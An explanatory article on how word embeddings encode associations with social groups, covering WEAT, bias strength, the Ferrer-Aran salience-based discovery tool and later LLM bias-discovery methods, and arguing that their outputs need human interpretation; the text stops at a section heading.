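# Why automated searches for bias in word embeddings need human interpretation

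## How word embeddings record associations with social groups

A word embedding is a model that gives each word in a body of text (a corpus) a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Engineers built embeddings to help computers process language, but social scientists also use them because the vectors reflect how people write about groups such as women and men, or Muslims and Christians. For example, a researcher can measure whether *career* is closer to men's names than to women's in a particular corpus. Some programs, known as discovery tools, search the whole vocabulary for words more closely associated with one group, without a list of suspected biases. These tools produce words and scores, but it is much less clear what those results show about the people who wrote the text or the people they wrote about.

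### From surroundings to vectors

In the 1950s linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings tend to turn up in similar surroundings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate it with *ongchoi*, a word few English readers have met. Someone who reads about ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi over rice and ongchoi leaves in salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* keep the same company. (It is water spinach.)

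The simplest way to record which words appear near each other is to count how often they do. In a Wikipedia corpus that Jurafsky and Martin use, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times and near *digital* 5 times, while *computer* occurs near *cherry* twice and near *digital* 1,670 times. A word's row of counts is a vector, but an unwieldy one, because it needs an entry for every other word in the vocabulary and most entries are zero.

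Word2vec, a software package from Google, produces much shorter vectors by way of a prediction task. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the version that matters here, skip-gram, which learns to predict the words around a given word. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, then added a cheap way of training it, negative sampling. The steps are these:

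1. Every word starts with a random vector of, say, 200 numbers.
2. The program moves through the corpus one word at a time and pairs each word with its neighbours. At "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", with a window of two words on either side, it pairs *apricot* with *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*.
3. For each real pair it draws a few random words from the vocabulary, such as *aardvark*, and pairs those with *apricot* as noise.
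4. It computes the probability that a pair is real as $1/(1+e^{-c \cdot w})$, where $c \cdot w$ is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Then it shifts the numbers slightly, so that the probability rises for *jam* and falls for *aardvark*.
5. After many passes through the corpus, the researcher throws the predictions away and keeps the vectors.

*Apricot* and *peach* end up with similar vectors even if no sentence contains both, because both appear near words such as *jam* and *tree*. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish words that often appear near each other, such as *wrote* and *book*, from words that have similar neighbours, such as *wrote* and *said*. Words with similar neighbours get similar vectors, so a word can be associated with women even if it never appears next to *she*.

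Training discards much of the information in a text. Mikolov and colleagues list indifference to word order as an inherent limitation of word vectors. "The nurse thanked the surgeon" and "the surgeon thanked the nurse" yield the same word pairs if the window is wide enough. "Women are weak" and "women are not weak" both pair *women* with *weak*. Each word also gets a single vector, even if it has several senses, so *mouse* has the same vector for the rodent and the computer accessory.

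An embedding also describes only the corpus it was trained on. Ferrer-Aran, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities*, trained a skip-gram model on 2.8 million comments from r/TheRedPill, a Reddit forum whose members hold that society disadvantages men and that men need a "sexual strategy" in response. About 106,000 people wrote the comments between 2012 and 2018. The researchers kept words that occurred at least ten times, used a four-word window and represented each word with 200 numbers. The resulting vectors record how that forum uses words such as *commitment* or *plate*, which may differ from how other people use them.

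### Cosine similarity and bias strength

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have longer count vectors, so a raw dot product would make them look similar to everything. When calculated from the Wikipedia counts for only three neighbours (*pie*, *data* and *computer*), the cosine between *information* and *digital* is 0.996, and the cosine between *information* and *cherry* is 0.018.

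Measuring a word's lean towards a social group takes one more step. The researcher chooses group words for each side, for example *she, her, daughter, mother* and *he, him, son, father*, and averages the vectors on each side into a single vector. Call the averages $c_1$ and $c_2$. The bias strength of a word $w$, in the definition that Ferrer-Aran and colleagues use, is

$$B = \cos(w, c_1) - \cos(w, c_2)$$

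A positive value means that the word leans towards the group behind $c_1$, a negative value that it leans towards the other.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let *she* be (1, 5) and *daughter* (5, 3), so that the women's average $c_1$ is (3, 4). Let *he* be (6, 1) and *son* (4, -1), so that the men's average $c_2$ is (5, 0). Both averages have length 5. Now take *wedding* at (4, 3), which also has length 5. Its dot product with $c_1$ is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and 24 divided by 25 gives a cosine of 0.96. Its dot product with $c_2$ is 20, which gives 0.80. The bias strength of *wedding* is therefore 0.16, a lean towards women. Two more invented words fill out the picture:

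| Word | Vector | Cosine with women's average | Cosine with men's average | Bias strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wedding* | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| *engine* | (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.92 | -0.06 |
| *granite* | (-24, -7) | -0.80 | -0.96 | 0.16 |

*Granite* has the same bias strength as *wedding*, even though its vector points away from both groups, because it points away from the men's average a little more. Bias strength measures only the difference between a word's similarities to the two groups, so a word can score as leaning towards women when the corpus hardly connects it with women at all.

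The exact formula makes fairly little difference. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues compared their measure with a rival, "direct bias", by listing the 300 adjectives in r/TheRedPill that leaned most towards each gender under each measure. For both genders, the lists had a Jaccard index (shared words divided by all the words on either list) of about 0.86, which means they shared roughly 277 of their 300 adjectives.

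### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known test for these associations is modeled on a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. In the IAT, people sort words into categories by pressing one of two buttons, each assigned to two categories. They respond faster when they associate the two categories on a button, such as flowers and pleasant words, and researchers use the difference in speed to measure the association.

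In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction times with cosines. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four word lists: two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as career words and family words. For each target word $w$ they compute

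$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

This is nearly bias strength again, except that it averages cosines where Ferrer-Aran and colleagues average vectors first. (For the invented *wedding*, averaging cosines gives 0.11 and not 0.16.) To get the test statistic, $S$, they add up the scores of all the words in $X$ and subtract the total for the words in $Y$.

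A permutation test then estimates how likely a random split of the target words is to produce such a gap. The test pools the words, splits them into two equal halves in every possible way, and computes $S$ for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger $S$ than the real one. Eight male and eight female names allow 12,870 splits, so a p-value of 0.001 means that no more than a dozen of them have a larger $S$ than the split by gender.

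For the size of the gap, Caliskan and colleagues divide the difference between the two target sets' mean scores by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words together. They ran the test on a ready-made embedding, GloVe, trained on 840 billion words of web text, and they reproduced every IAT result they tried:

| Comparison | Effect size, people (IAT) | Effect size, words (WEAT) |
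|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American or African American names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names with career or family words | 0.72 | 1.81 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the columns, since the "subjects" of a WEAT are words, so the last row doesn't show that web text is more than twice as biased as people. The WEAT effect size also can never exceed 2, because its divisor covers both target sets together. A score of 1.81 means that hardly any male name scores like a female one, but the difference in cosines could still be small. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT results because Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

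The WEAT can detect an association only after someone has suspected it and written word lists to test for it. Discovery tools don't require this.

### Three things people call bias

Bias strength and the WEAT both measure a statistical association, in which a word shares more of its contexts in a corpus with one group's words than with the other's. People also use "bias" to mean a stereotype that somebody holds, or harmful treatment of a group. Much confusion about embeddings comes from failing to distinguish these three meanings.

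A lean can be harmless. Machine-learning researchers often use "bias" to mean any prior information, which includes the association of flowers with pleasantness. A lean can also reflect the world accurately. When Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender lean of 50 occupation words with the share of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015, they found a correlation of 0.90. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, took the same kind of cosine difference from Japanese texts of 1900 to 1998 and found a correlation of only 0.364 across 18 occupations. They call the measure the "gender stereotype value". That label includes an interpretation, because a number that partly follows who holds which job cannot by itself measure what people believe about women.

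*Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) defines stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations that ascribe fixed characteristics to people because of their group. Following sociologists, it distinguishes stereotypes from prejudice, which is a negative feeling towards a group, and from discrimination, which is behaviour that disadvantages the group. A stereotype is a belief, such as the paper's example "Women are naturally bad at driving", which is a general claim about what women are like. The cosine between two word vectors measures how similar the vectors are and does not express a claim.

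To find harmful treatment, researchers have to study what happens to people. Caliskan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on names from that study and found that the European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words. They reasonably count this as support for the idea that implicit bias helps explain the employers' choices, but Bertrand and Mullainathan established the discrimination by counting interview offers.

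In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or fails to recognise that it exists. They read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent ethical concern behind them and 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none. They want researchers to state what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, which a formula for $B$ cannot determine.

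A word can lean towards a social group without reflecting a stereotype or causing harm. *McBE* (2025), a Chinese test set for bias in language models, borrows the example of a man who goes to a mosque. He is more likely to be Muslim than Christian or Jewish, and *McBE* classes this as a cultural difference rather than bias because it is factual and not discriminatory. In most corpora, *mosque* would lean strongly towards group words for Muslims because Muslims pray there.

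But *mosque* could get the same score from a corpus of prayer timetables as from a forum where people campaign to keep mosques out of their town. Someone reading the posts could quickly tell the difference. We therefore need more than a statistical association to draw conclusions about people.

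## How a discovery tool finds biased concepts

### What a predefined test misses

The most obvious biases to test for with a WEAT can be the wrong ones in an unusual community. In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) ran gender tests from Caliskan and colleagues on r/TheRedPill. They found that the forum's language associates men with career and women with family (p = 0.013), but found no significant association of men with science and maths (p = 0.411) or of women with the arts (p = 0.366). The same tests on an embedding of Google News articles all gave significant results.

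r/TheRedPill probably looks less biased about gender than the news on those tests because they contain the wrong words. Their lists include *algebra*, *geometry*, *sculpture* and *symphony*, which few people discuss on a forum about sexual strategy. The forum also has its own vocabulary. A *unicorn* is the girl of your dreams, who doesn't exist according to the forum's glossary, and a *plate* is a person whom somebody uses for sex. Someone writing a list of gendered words in advance would not have included *plate*.

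A discovery tool needs much less input. For r/TheRedPill, the researchers supplied only eight words for each group (*sister, female, woman, girl, daughter, she, hers, her* and *brother, male, man, boy, son, he, his, him*). The same four researchers then revised the tool and published the revised version in its final form in 2021, as Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (Ferrer and Ferrer-Aran are the same person). The steps below describe the revised version.

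### Salience

The simplest way to search is to compute the bias strength of every word and take the highest-ranked ones. The 2020 version did this, and rare words reached the top of the list too easily. *Tactician* had the third-strongest bias towards men of any adjective in r/TheRedPill, although it occurred only 29 times in the whole corpus. Researchers can learn little about what a community discusses from such a rare word, and its vector is unreliable because the program learned it from so few examples.

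Ferrer-Aran and colleagues therefore rank words by salience, which combines bias strength with how common the word is:

$$\text{Sal}(w) = \left(1 - \frac{R(w) - 1}{|V| - 1}\right) \cdot \frac{B(w)}{\max_{v \in V} B(v)}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary and $R(w)$ is the word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most common word. The first factor falls from 1 for the most common word to 0 for the rarest. The second is the word's bias strength divided by the strongest bias in the vocabulary. A word biased toward the other group gets a negative score, so the program calculates the scores twice, once for each group.

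The 2020 paper gives enough figures to calculate the effect of this. Its vocabulary has 59,712 words. *Bumble*, a dating app that the software mistook for an adjective, has a bias strength of 0.245 and a frequency rank of 8,778. Its first factor is 1 − 8,777/59,711, or 0.853, and multiplying by 0.245 gives 0.209. *Casual* leans less towards women, at 0.224, but its rank is 1,834, so its first factor is 0.969 and its product is 0.217, which puts it ahead of *bumble*. Normalising would divide both products by the same number, so their order would not change.

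| Word | Leans towards | Bias strength | Frequency rank | Product before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *bumble* | women | 0.245 | 8,778 | 0.209 |
| *casual* | women | 0.224 | 1,834 | 0.217 |
| *flirtatious* | women | 0.205 | 12,305 | 0.163 |
| *unicorn* | women | 0.186 | 1,541 | 0.181 |
| *visionary* | men | 0.265 | 22,815 | 0.164 |
| *tactician* | men | 0.229 | 38,426 | 0.082 |

This is only an illustration, because the researchers trained a separate model for the revised version. Its figures will differ somewhat, but the pattern should be similar. The score for *tactician* falls by almost two thirds, and *unicorn* moves above *flirtatious*.

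The formula uses ranks because raw counts would outweigh everything else in it. In any large text, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *Casual* occurs 6,773 times in the corpus and *bumble* 648 times, so raw counts would give *casual* about ten times the weight of *bumble*. With ranks, their values are 0.97 and 0.85.

### From words to clusters

The program next computes the mean and standard deviation of the salience scores across the whole vocabulary, and keeps each word whose score is at least $n$ standard deviations above the mean. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues set $n$ to 4. In r/TheRedPill, where they looked at nouns, adjectives and verbs, this left 216 words for women and 194 for men, well under 1% of the vocabulary. They compare $n$ to a zoom, because a lower value lets in more words with weaker or rarer leanings.

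A list of 216 words is still hard to interpret, so the program groups similar words with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means picks $k$ points as centres, assigns each word vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Somebody has to choose $k$, and here the program does so by trying every number from two upwards and comparing the results by their silhouette score. For one word, let $a$ be its average distance to the other words in its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the words in the nearest other cluster. The word's silhouette is

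$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A word's score is close to 1 when the word is close to the other words in its cluster and far from the nearest other cluster, and it falls below 0 when the word would fit better in that other cluster. The program averages the scores over all words and keeps the clustering with the highest average. Since k-means can give different results from different starting points, the program repeats the search 200 times.

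The women's words in r/TheRedPill formed 93 clusters and the men's formed 102. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues call each cluster a biased concept, though the clusters average only 2.3 words for women and 1.9 for men. The largest has ten words and the smallest have one.

The program then uses the WEAT as a filter, testing whether each women's cluster differs from each men's cluster in its association with the two lists of group words. It keeps only clusters that differ significantly from every cluster on the other side. r/TheRedPill has 9,486 such pairs, so some tests would come out significant by chance. The program therefore applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that aims to keep false positives to 10% of the results that pass. Every comparison passed, which isn't very surprising because the program had picked the words for their lean toward one group.

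### Labels and rankings

To show what the clusters are about, the program looks up their words in USAS, the semantic tagging system of UCREL, a language research centre at Lancaster University. Its categories were originally based on Tom McArthur's *Longman Lexicon of Contemporary English* (1981), which arranges words by topic. USAS has 21 broad fields and 232 finer tags, according to *The UCREL semantic analysis system*, and relies on a hand-compiled word list. It also has seven methods for choosing between a word's possible meanings. Some of these use the surrounding text, but a cluster is only a list of words and gives them little context.

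Each cluster gets the tag that is most common among its words. A typical cluster has about two words, so a single word often decides the label. The program then calculates each semantic category's share of the labelled clusters on each side. In r/TheRedPill, relationships and appearance rank high for women, and power and warfare rank high for men.

The labels give an overview, and three rankings of the individual clusters supply the detail. For a cluster $C$ they are

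$$R_f(C) = \sum_{w \in C} F(w) \qquad R_e(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C} B(w) \qquad R_s(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C} SA(w)$$

$F(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs, $B(w)$ is its bias strength, and $SA(w)$ is a sentiment score between -1 and 1. The sentiment scores come from a ready-made tool in the nltk software library, applied here to each word on its own. The frequency ranking uses a sum, which favors clusters with more words, while the other two rankings use averages.

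The researcher finally sees a chart of the top five clusters in each ranking, each named after its most frequent word. For r/TheRedPill, the most frequent women's cluster is *sex* and the most frequent men's cluster is *redpill*. *Commitment* and *exclusive* are among the most positive clusters for women. The men's charts include *leader*, *genius* and *trump*. The *trump* cluster also contains *obama*, presumably because it groups powerful men regardless of their politics.

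### What changed from the 2020 version

| Step | 2020 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | Bias strength, with a hand-picked cut-off | Salience, with a cut-off at $n$ standard deviations |
| Parts of speech on Reddit | Adjectives | Nouns, adjectives and verbs |
| Number of clusters | 15% of the number of words | Whatever gives the highest silhouette score |
| Filter | None | WEAT against all clusters on the other side |
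| Clusters that USAS can't label | Take the label of the nearest labelled cluster | Stay out of the category chart for Google News |
| Detailed view | Ranks of labels, with average sentiment | Rankings by frequency, strength and sentiment |

Most of these changes replace a human choice with a rule, which makes the tool easier to run on a new corpus and harder for researchers to tune towards the results they expect. Researchers still make some choices, such as the group words and the value of $n$. The team also trained new models with other settings, and on random halves of the comments, to check whether the categories stayed similar.

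USAS often has no entry for slang, so the tool can't label some clusters. In the 2020 version, a cluster containing only *interracial* had no label, so the program gave it the label of its nearest neighbour, a cluster of *lesbian* and *bisexual*, and filed it under intimate and sexual relationships. The later version leaves unlabelled clusters out. This is more honest than borrowing a label, but the overview then loses words that are often the community's own inventions, which are the main reason for using a discovery tool on a forum like this.

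### The corpora and what came out

Ferrer-Aran and colleagues ran the revised tool on two Reddit forums and on the Google News embedding. The second forum was r/atheism, with 8.7 million comments from about 700,000 people. They compared Islam with Christianity there, using group words such as *ramadan*, *mosque* and *sultan* for Islam and *baptism*, *gospel* and *church* for Christianity.

| Corpus | Vocabulary | Groups | Salient words | Clusters | Words per cluster |
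|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/TheRedPill | 59,712 | Women / men | 216 / 194 | 93 / 102 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| r/atheism | 81,114 | Islam / Christianity | 516 / 381 | 188 / 178 | 2.7 / 2.1 |
| Google News | 3 million words and phrases | Women / men | 1,545 / 1,271 | 508 / 552 | 3.0 / 2.3 |

In r/atheism, the most frequent clusters for Christianity, such as *heaven*, *sin* and *teachings*, concern doctrine. Several of those for Islam concern violence, and the cluster named *violence* also contains *terrorism*, *jihad* and *extremism*. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues think this suggests anti-Muslim sentiment, but add that someone would need to look at how people used the words to be sure.

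The clusters that lean most strongly towards Islam are mostly names. The cluster *ali* also contains *hirsi* and *ayaan*. A reader who follows the news will recognise Ayaan Hirsi Ali, an activist and prominent critic of Islam. The program's output shows only that the three words occur in similar contexts and lean towards the Islam list. It doesn't show who she is or whether the commenters were citing, defending or attacking her.

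### The check against Google News

A tool that searches for unknown biases is hard to test because there is no list of correct answers to check its results against. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues therefore used a corpus in which other researchers had already found some biases. Earlier work had found that the Google News embedding associated women with family and the arts, and men with career, science and maths. If the discovery tool works, its results should include these associations without anyone specifying them in advance.

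To compare the two, the researchers matched each of the old word lists to USAS categories and counted the clusters in them. Career, for example, became "Money & commerce in industry" and "Power, organizing", and family became "Kin" and "People". The career categories had twice as many clusters for men as for women. The family categories had three times as many for women as for men, and the arts categories five times as many. Science and maths had only a handful of clusters, though more of them leaned towards men than towards women.

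The 2020 version did the same with the 5,000 most biased nouns and adjectives for each gender. It found 38 career clusters for men and 24 for women, 19 family clusters for men and 38 for women, and 1 arts cluster for men and 4 for women. The gender differences went in the same direction in both versions, even though the selection of words changed a good deal.

This is decent evidence that the tool picks up real patterns, but it is weaker than the ratios suggest. The old test for the arts used *poetry*, *sculpture*, *symphony* and *drama*, while the tool's "Arts and crafts" words include *knitting* and *crochet* for women and *blacksmith* for men. Both results are labelled "arts", but associating women with crochet is different from associating them with symphonies. Many of the other words are gendered by definition. *Niece*, *brides*, *chairwoman* and *manageress* would be associated with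 women even in a corpus without stereotypes, because they refer to women. The results of the check therefore partly reflect that English has more such words in some categories than in others.

The tool also found associations that earlier predefined tests hadn't covered. Clothes, anatomy, personal care and judgement of appearance were among the most common categories for women, with clusters such as *lipsticks*, *beautiful* and *cutest*. Men's clusters more often concerned power, violence, religion and sports. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues report that the appearance associations gave more significant WEAT results than the family, career, arts and science associations used in earlier tests. This is the paper's best argument for discovery tools, because researchers had spent years testing Google News, one of the most studied embeddings, with word lists from psychology that left out what may be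 the stronger association.

However, more than half of the women's clusters (273 of 508) and nearly half of the men's (260 of 552) had no USAS label and don't count towards any category, so the appearance finding describes only the clusters that the dictionary covers. No predefined test had shown these associations before, but an earlier discovery tool had already found words such as *tiara*, *blonde* and *sparkly* near a group of women's names in the same embedding. The researchers nonetheless call it surprising that nobody had attested the associations.

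### Letting the program find the groups

That tool came from Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, and it goes a step further in doing without human input. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues have to decide that they want to compare women with men. Swinger and colleagues give their program a list of first names from United States birth records, and the program works out the groups as well. It has four steps:

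1. It removes names with other common meanings, such as *May* and *Virginia*, and then uses k-means to sort the remaining names into 12 groups by their vectors.
2. It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 categories in the same way. These turn out to be topics such as food, sports and occupations.
3. Within each category it picks three words for each group of names. A word is eligible only for the group it is closest to. Among the eligible words it chooses those with the highest value of $(\bar{X}_i - \mu) \cdot (\bar{w} - \bar{A}_j)$, where $\bar{X}_i$ is the average vector of the names in the group, $\mu$ is the average across all the groups, $\bar{w}$ is the word and $\bar{A}_j$ is the average of the category.
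4. It checks whether chance could produce scores that high. It rotates all the word vectors at random while the name vectors stay put, which destroys any real relationship between them, and runs the selection again. It does this 10,000 times and counts how often the random version scores at least as well.

The formula in the third step gives a food word a high score for a group if the word differs from the average food word in the same direction as the group's names differ from the average name. In the Google News embedding, the program picked *tortillas, salsa, tequila* for the group that includes Miguel and Violeta, and *kosher, hummus, bagel* for the group that includes Yael and Moses.

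The program was given no data on gender, ethnicity or age when it grouped the names. When Swinger and colleagues checked the demographics afterwards, some groups were 98% female, one was 70% Hispanic, and the groups' average birth years ranged from 1968 to 1993. One group consisted of Israeli names, which an American researcher working from a standard list of minorities might well have left out.

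The program outputs a table with a row for each category and a column for each group of names. With 64 categories and 12 groups, the table can hold 768 sets of three words, and in Google News 235 of them were significant. They range from words about cuisine to *deported* and *drug trafficking*, which the program associated with the largely Hispanic group. The table doesn't separate the harmless entries from the offensive ones, so Swinger and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate them.

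A program that finds the groups automatically can only find groups with distinctive names. It produced no group of mainly Asian American first names, no matter how many clusters the researchers asked for. They suspect that this has to do with how Asian American parents name their children. When they used surnames instead, a group with *Yu*, *Feng* and *Nakamura* appeared. A researcher who starts from a list of group words at least knows which groups are in the study.

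### Newer tools

Since then, much of the work has moved from word embeddings to large language models, but some tools still examine a collection of texts and have similar problems. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) first ranks words by how much more often they occur with one ethnic group than with the others. For "arab" this gave mostly proper nouns, much like the names in r/atheism. For "white" it gave *supremacist*, without showing whether the writers meant it as criticism. The researchers then added a measure of regard, meaning how favourably a text presents a group. The output was still a ranked list of words, but it had less clutter, and the list for "arab" now included *generosity* and *terrorist*.

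*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses "bias" for any slant in a dataset, whether or not it concerns a social group. It turns the whole dataset into a single vector and lists the 20 nearest words out of 50,000. Somebody then reads the list and guesses what the slant is. For a dataset with a slant towards Catholicism, the list can contain words such as *spirituality* and *god*. A reader can tell that the slant is religious but may not be able to tell which religion it involves.

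Some new methods for finding biases in a corpus are not discovery tools. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by women, most of them from the nineteenth century, and broke down its internal activity to see which themes it had absorbed. But they matched that activity to 11 concepts chosen beforehand, such as marriage, duty and class, so any theme outside those 11 would have gone unlabelled.

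Researchers can study a language model's biases by having it write something. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, asked three models for short stories about characters of a given gender, race or religion in 87 everyday places. A fourth model listed each character's main traits. Their program then merged traits that meant the same thing, kept those whose frequency differed significantly between groups, and used the fourth model to remove any that were true by definition, such as "female" for women.

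The tool finds many associations for each group. With one of the models, stories about a single character yielded 113 for men and 968 for Muslims. Some are unexpected, such as the association between Black characters and entrepreneurship. Others, such as the association between Buddhist characters and meditation, resemble the mosque example.

The scoring rule is also looser than it sounds, because a trait counts as distinctive for a group if it is more frequent there than in the group where it is least frequent. With four racial groups, a trait can therefore be "distinctive" for three of them at once. In stories set in legal and policy settings, for example, *anxious* is a top association for both white and Asian characters. Pan and colleagues checked samples by hand, including 50 stories and 100 associations, and found few errors. They checked whether the model had read the stories correctly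 and removed the definitional traits, but not whether any of the associations is a stereotype.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) did ask people that kind of question in *StereoTales*. They had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to fill in the rest. Three other models then extracted the character's profile. The researchers kept a pair of attributes if the association was statistically significant and the second attribute appeared at least twice as often as usual when the prompt specified the first. 1,580 associations met both criteria.

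The team deliberately left it to 247 people recruited in Britain to judge which of these associations were harmful, with about eight people rating each one. By a strict criterion, 15% of the models' associations were harmful, including a link between Jewish characters and financial professions that appeared in 12 of the 23 models. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that British raters may not recognise a stereotype that is current only in, say, Hindi or Ukrainian, so the true share could be higher.

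Their search is also narrower than the embedding tools' searches. Nobody has to name the pairs in advance, but both halves of each pair come from a fixed list of 79 values, such as "rural" or "retired", so a pipeline like this could not have discovered *plate*.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, study decisions instead of stories. They gave seven language models job, loan and university applications, and looked for anything that swayed the outcome without appearing in the model's stated reasons. A language model reads 30 applications from each set and proposes features that might matter. Their program then produces two versions of many applications, one with a proposed feature and one without, and compares the decisions.

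The tool outputs a list of features, each with the size of its effect. The features included gender and race, which earlier researchers had found by hand, and some that nobody had listed, such as formal writing in loan applications. One model invited job applicants to an interview four percentage points more often if they spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

Effects on decisions are much closer to discrimination than cosines are, and the paired applications make it easier to identify what caused them. But the program can't test a feature that the language model doesn't propose, a limitation similar to the WEAT's. Changing one feature can also change others by accident. A second language model screened the edited applications for this and rejected 42% of the proposed features, though its ratings didn't always agree with human annotators'.

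Arcuschin and colleagues leave the final judgement to the tool's user. They describe each result as a candidate for an audit and "not as a finding of discrimination". A preference for formal writing might be unfair to immigrants, or a lender might be able to defend it, and the effect size is the same in both cases.

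## How positive sentiment can hide demeaning framing

A discovery tool can return a hundred clusters for each group, and sorting them by sentiment can quickly find some of the harmful ones. In r/atheism, for example, the most negative clusters for Islam include *violent*, *attacks* and *insult*, which deserve a closer look. But sorting by sentiment can miss clusters that demean a group in cheerful language, because they rank as positive.

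Sentiment is how positive or negative the language is. Framing is the role in which a text casts a group, for example as people who act or as objects for others to judge. Either can change without the other, as four invented sentences show:

| Sentence | Role of the woman or women | Framing | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a great surgeon. | Skilled professional | Respectful | 0.62 |
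| She would look great on my arm. | Accessory | Demeaning | 0.62 |
| She wrote about horrible working conditions. | Critic | Respectful | -0.54 |
| Women are horrible drivers. | Incompetent by nature | Demeaning | -0.54 |

The scores come from word ratings in *VADER* (2014), Hutto and Gilbert's paper on the sentiment tool that Ferrer-Aran and colleagues applied to Reddit. Only *great* and *horrible* affect the scores, so the surgeon example gets the same score as the accessory example, and the critic example gets the same score as the drivers example.

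### The *casual* cluster

One of the women's clusters in r/TheRedPill, named *casual*, contains words with positive sentiment scores. In everyday English, *casual* suggests ease. But according to Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, forum members use these words to discuss casual relationships with women "in order to conquer as many of them as possible", which objectifies the women.

Casual sex isn't demeaning in itself, since both people may want it. A woman who writes that she is looking for something casual is stating her own wishes. The researchers object to the forum's version, which treats women as conquests to add up. The word *casual* has the same sentiment score in both kinds of text.

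The researchers say the semantic categories make their reading clear, because sexual relationships, appearance and objects are among the most common ones for women. They don't quote any comments that contain the word or list the rest of the cluster. Their reading is plausible, given that the forum describes its subject as "sexual strategy", but readers have to take it largely on trust.

As with *casual*, positive sentiment can hide demeaning framing in *commitment* and *exclusive*, two of the most positive women's clusters. Ferrer-Aran and colleagues connect them to the forum's concern with promiscuity and to its "evolutionary" explanations of women's loyalty. Without that context, they could be read as praise of faithful partners.

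The largest mismatch is in the 2020 version of the study, where Ferrer and colleagues give the average sentiment of the main semantic categories in r/TheRedPill:

| Semantic category | Rank for women | Rank for men | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of appearance | 3 | 40 | 0.475 |
| Egoism | none | 5 | 0.090 |
| Power, organizing | 61 | 1 | 0.087 |
| Relationship: intimate/sexual | 2 | 30 | -0.035 |
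| Anatomy and physiology | 1 | 25 | -0.120 |

Judgement of appearance has the highest average sentiment of any category listed, more than five times that of power. Someone who looked only at sentiment might conclude that the forum's members are kindest when they rate women's looks. Power, the top category for men, scores close to neutral, although most people would rather be known for leadership than rated highly for their looks.

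The pattern also appears outside a misogynist forum, in the Google News embedding. There, the most positive clusters for women include *cutest*, *beautiful*, *gorgeous* and *ravishing*, and Ferrer-Aran and colleagues note that *heroine* is the only top cluster that doesn't concern looks. The most positive clusters for men contain words such as *heroics*, *heroes*, *absolved* and *jokester*, which mostly concern what men do. Yet Ferrer and colleagues found no relevant difference between the average sentiment of women's and men's clusters in the same embedding.

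The praise that leans towards women differs in kind from the praise that leans towards men, and an average sentiment score can't show that difference. But calling one woman gorgeous doesn't necessarily demean her. The tool also lists only words that lean towards one group, so it leaves out praise that women and men receive equally often and makes the news look more focused on women's looks than it is.

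### How VADER scores a word

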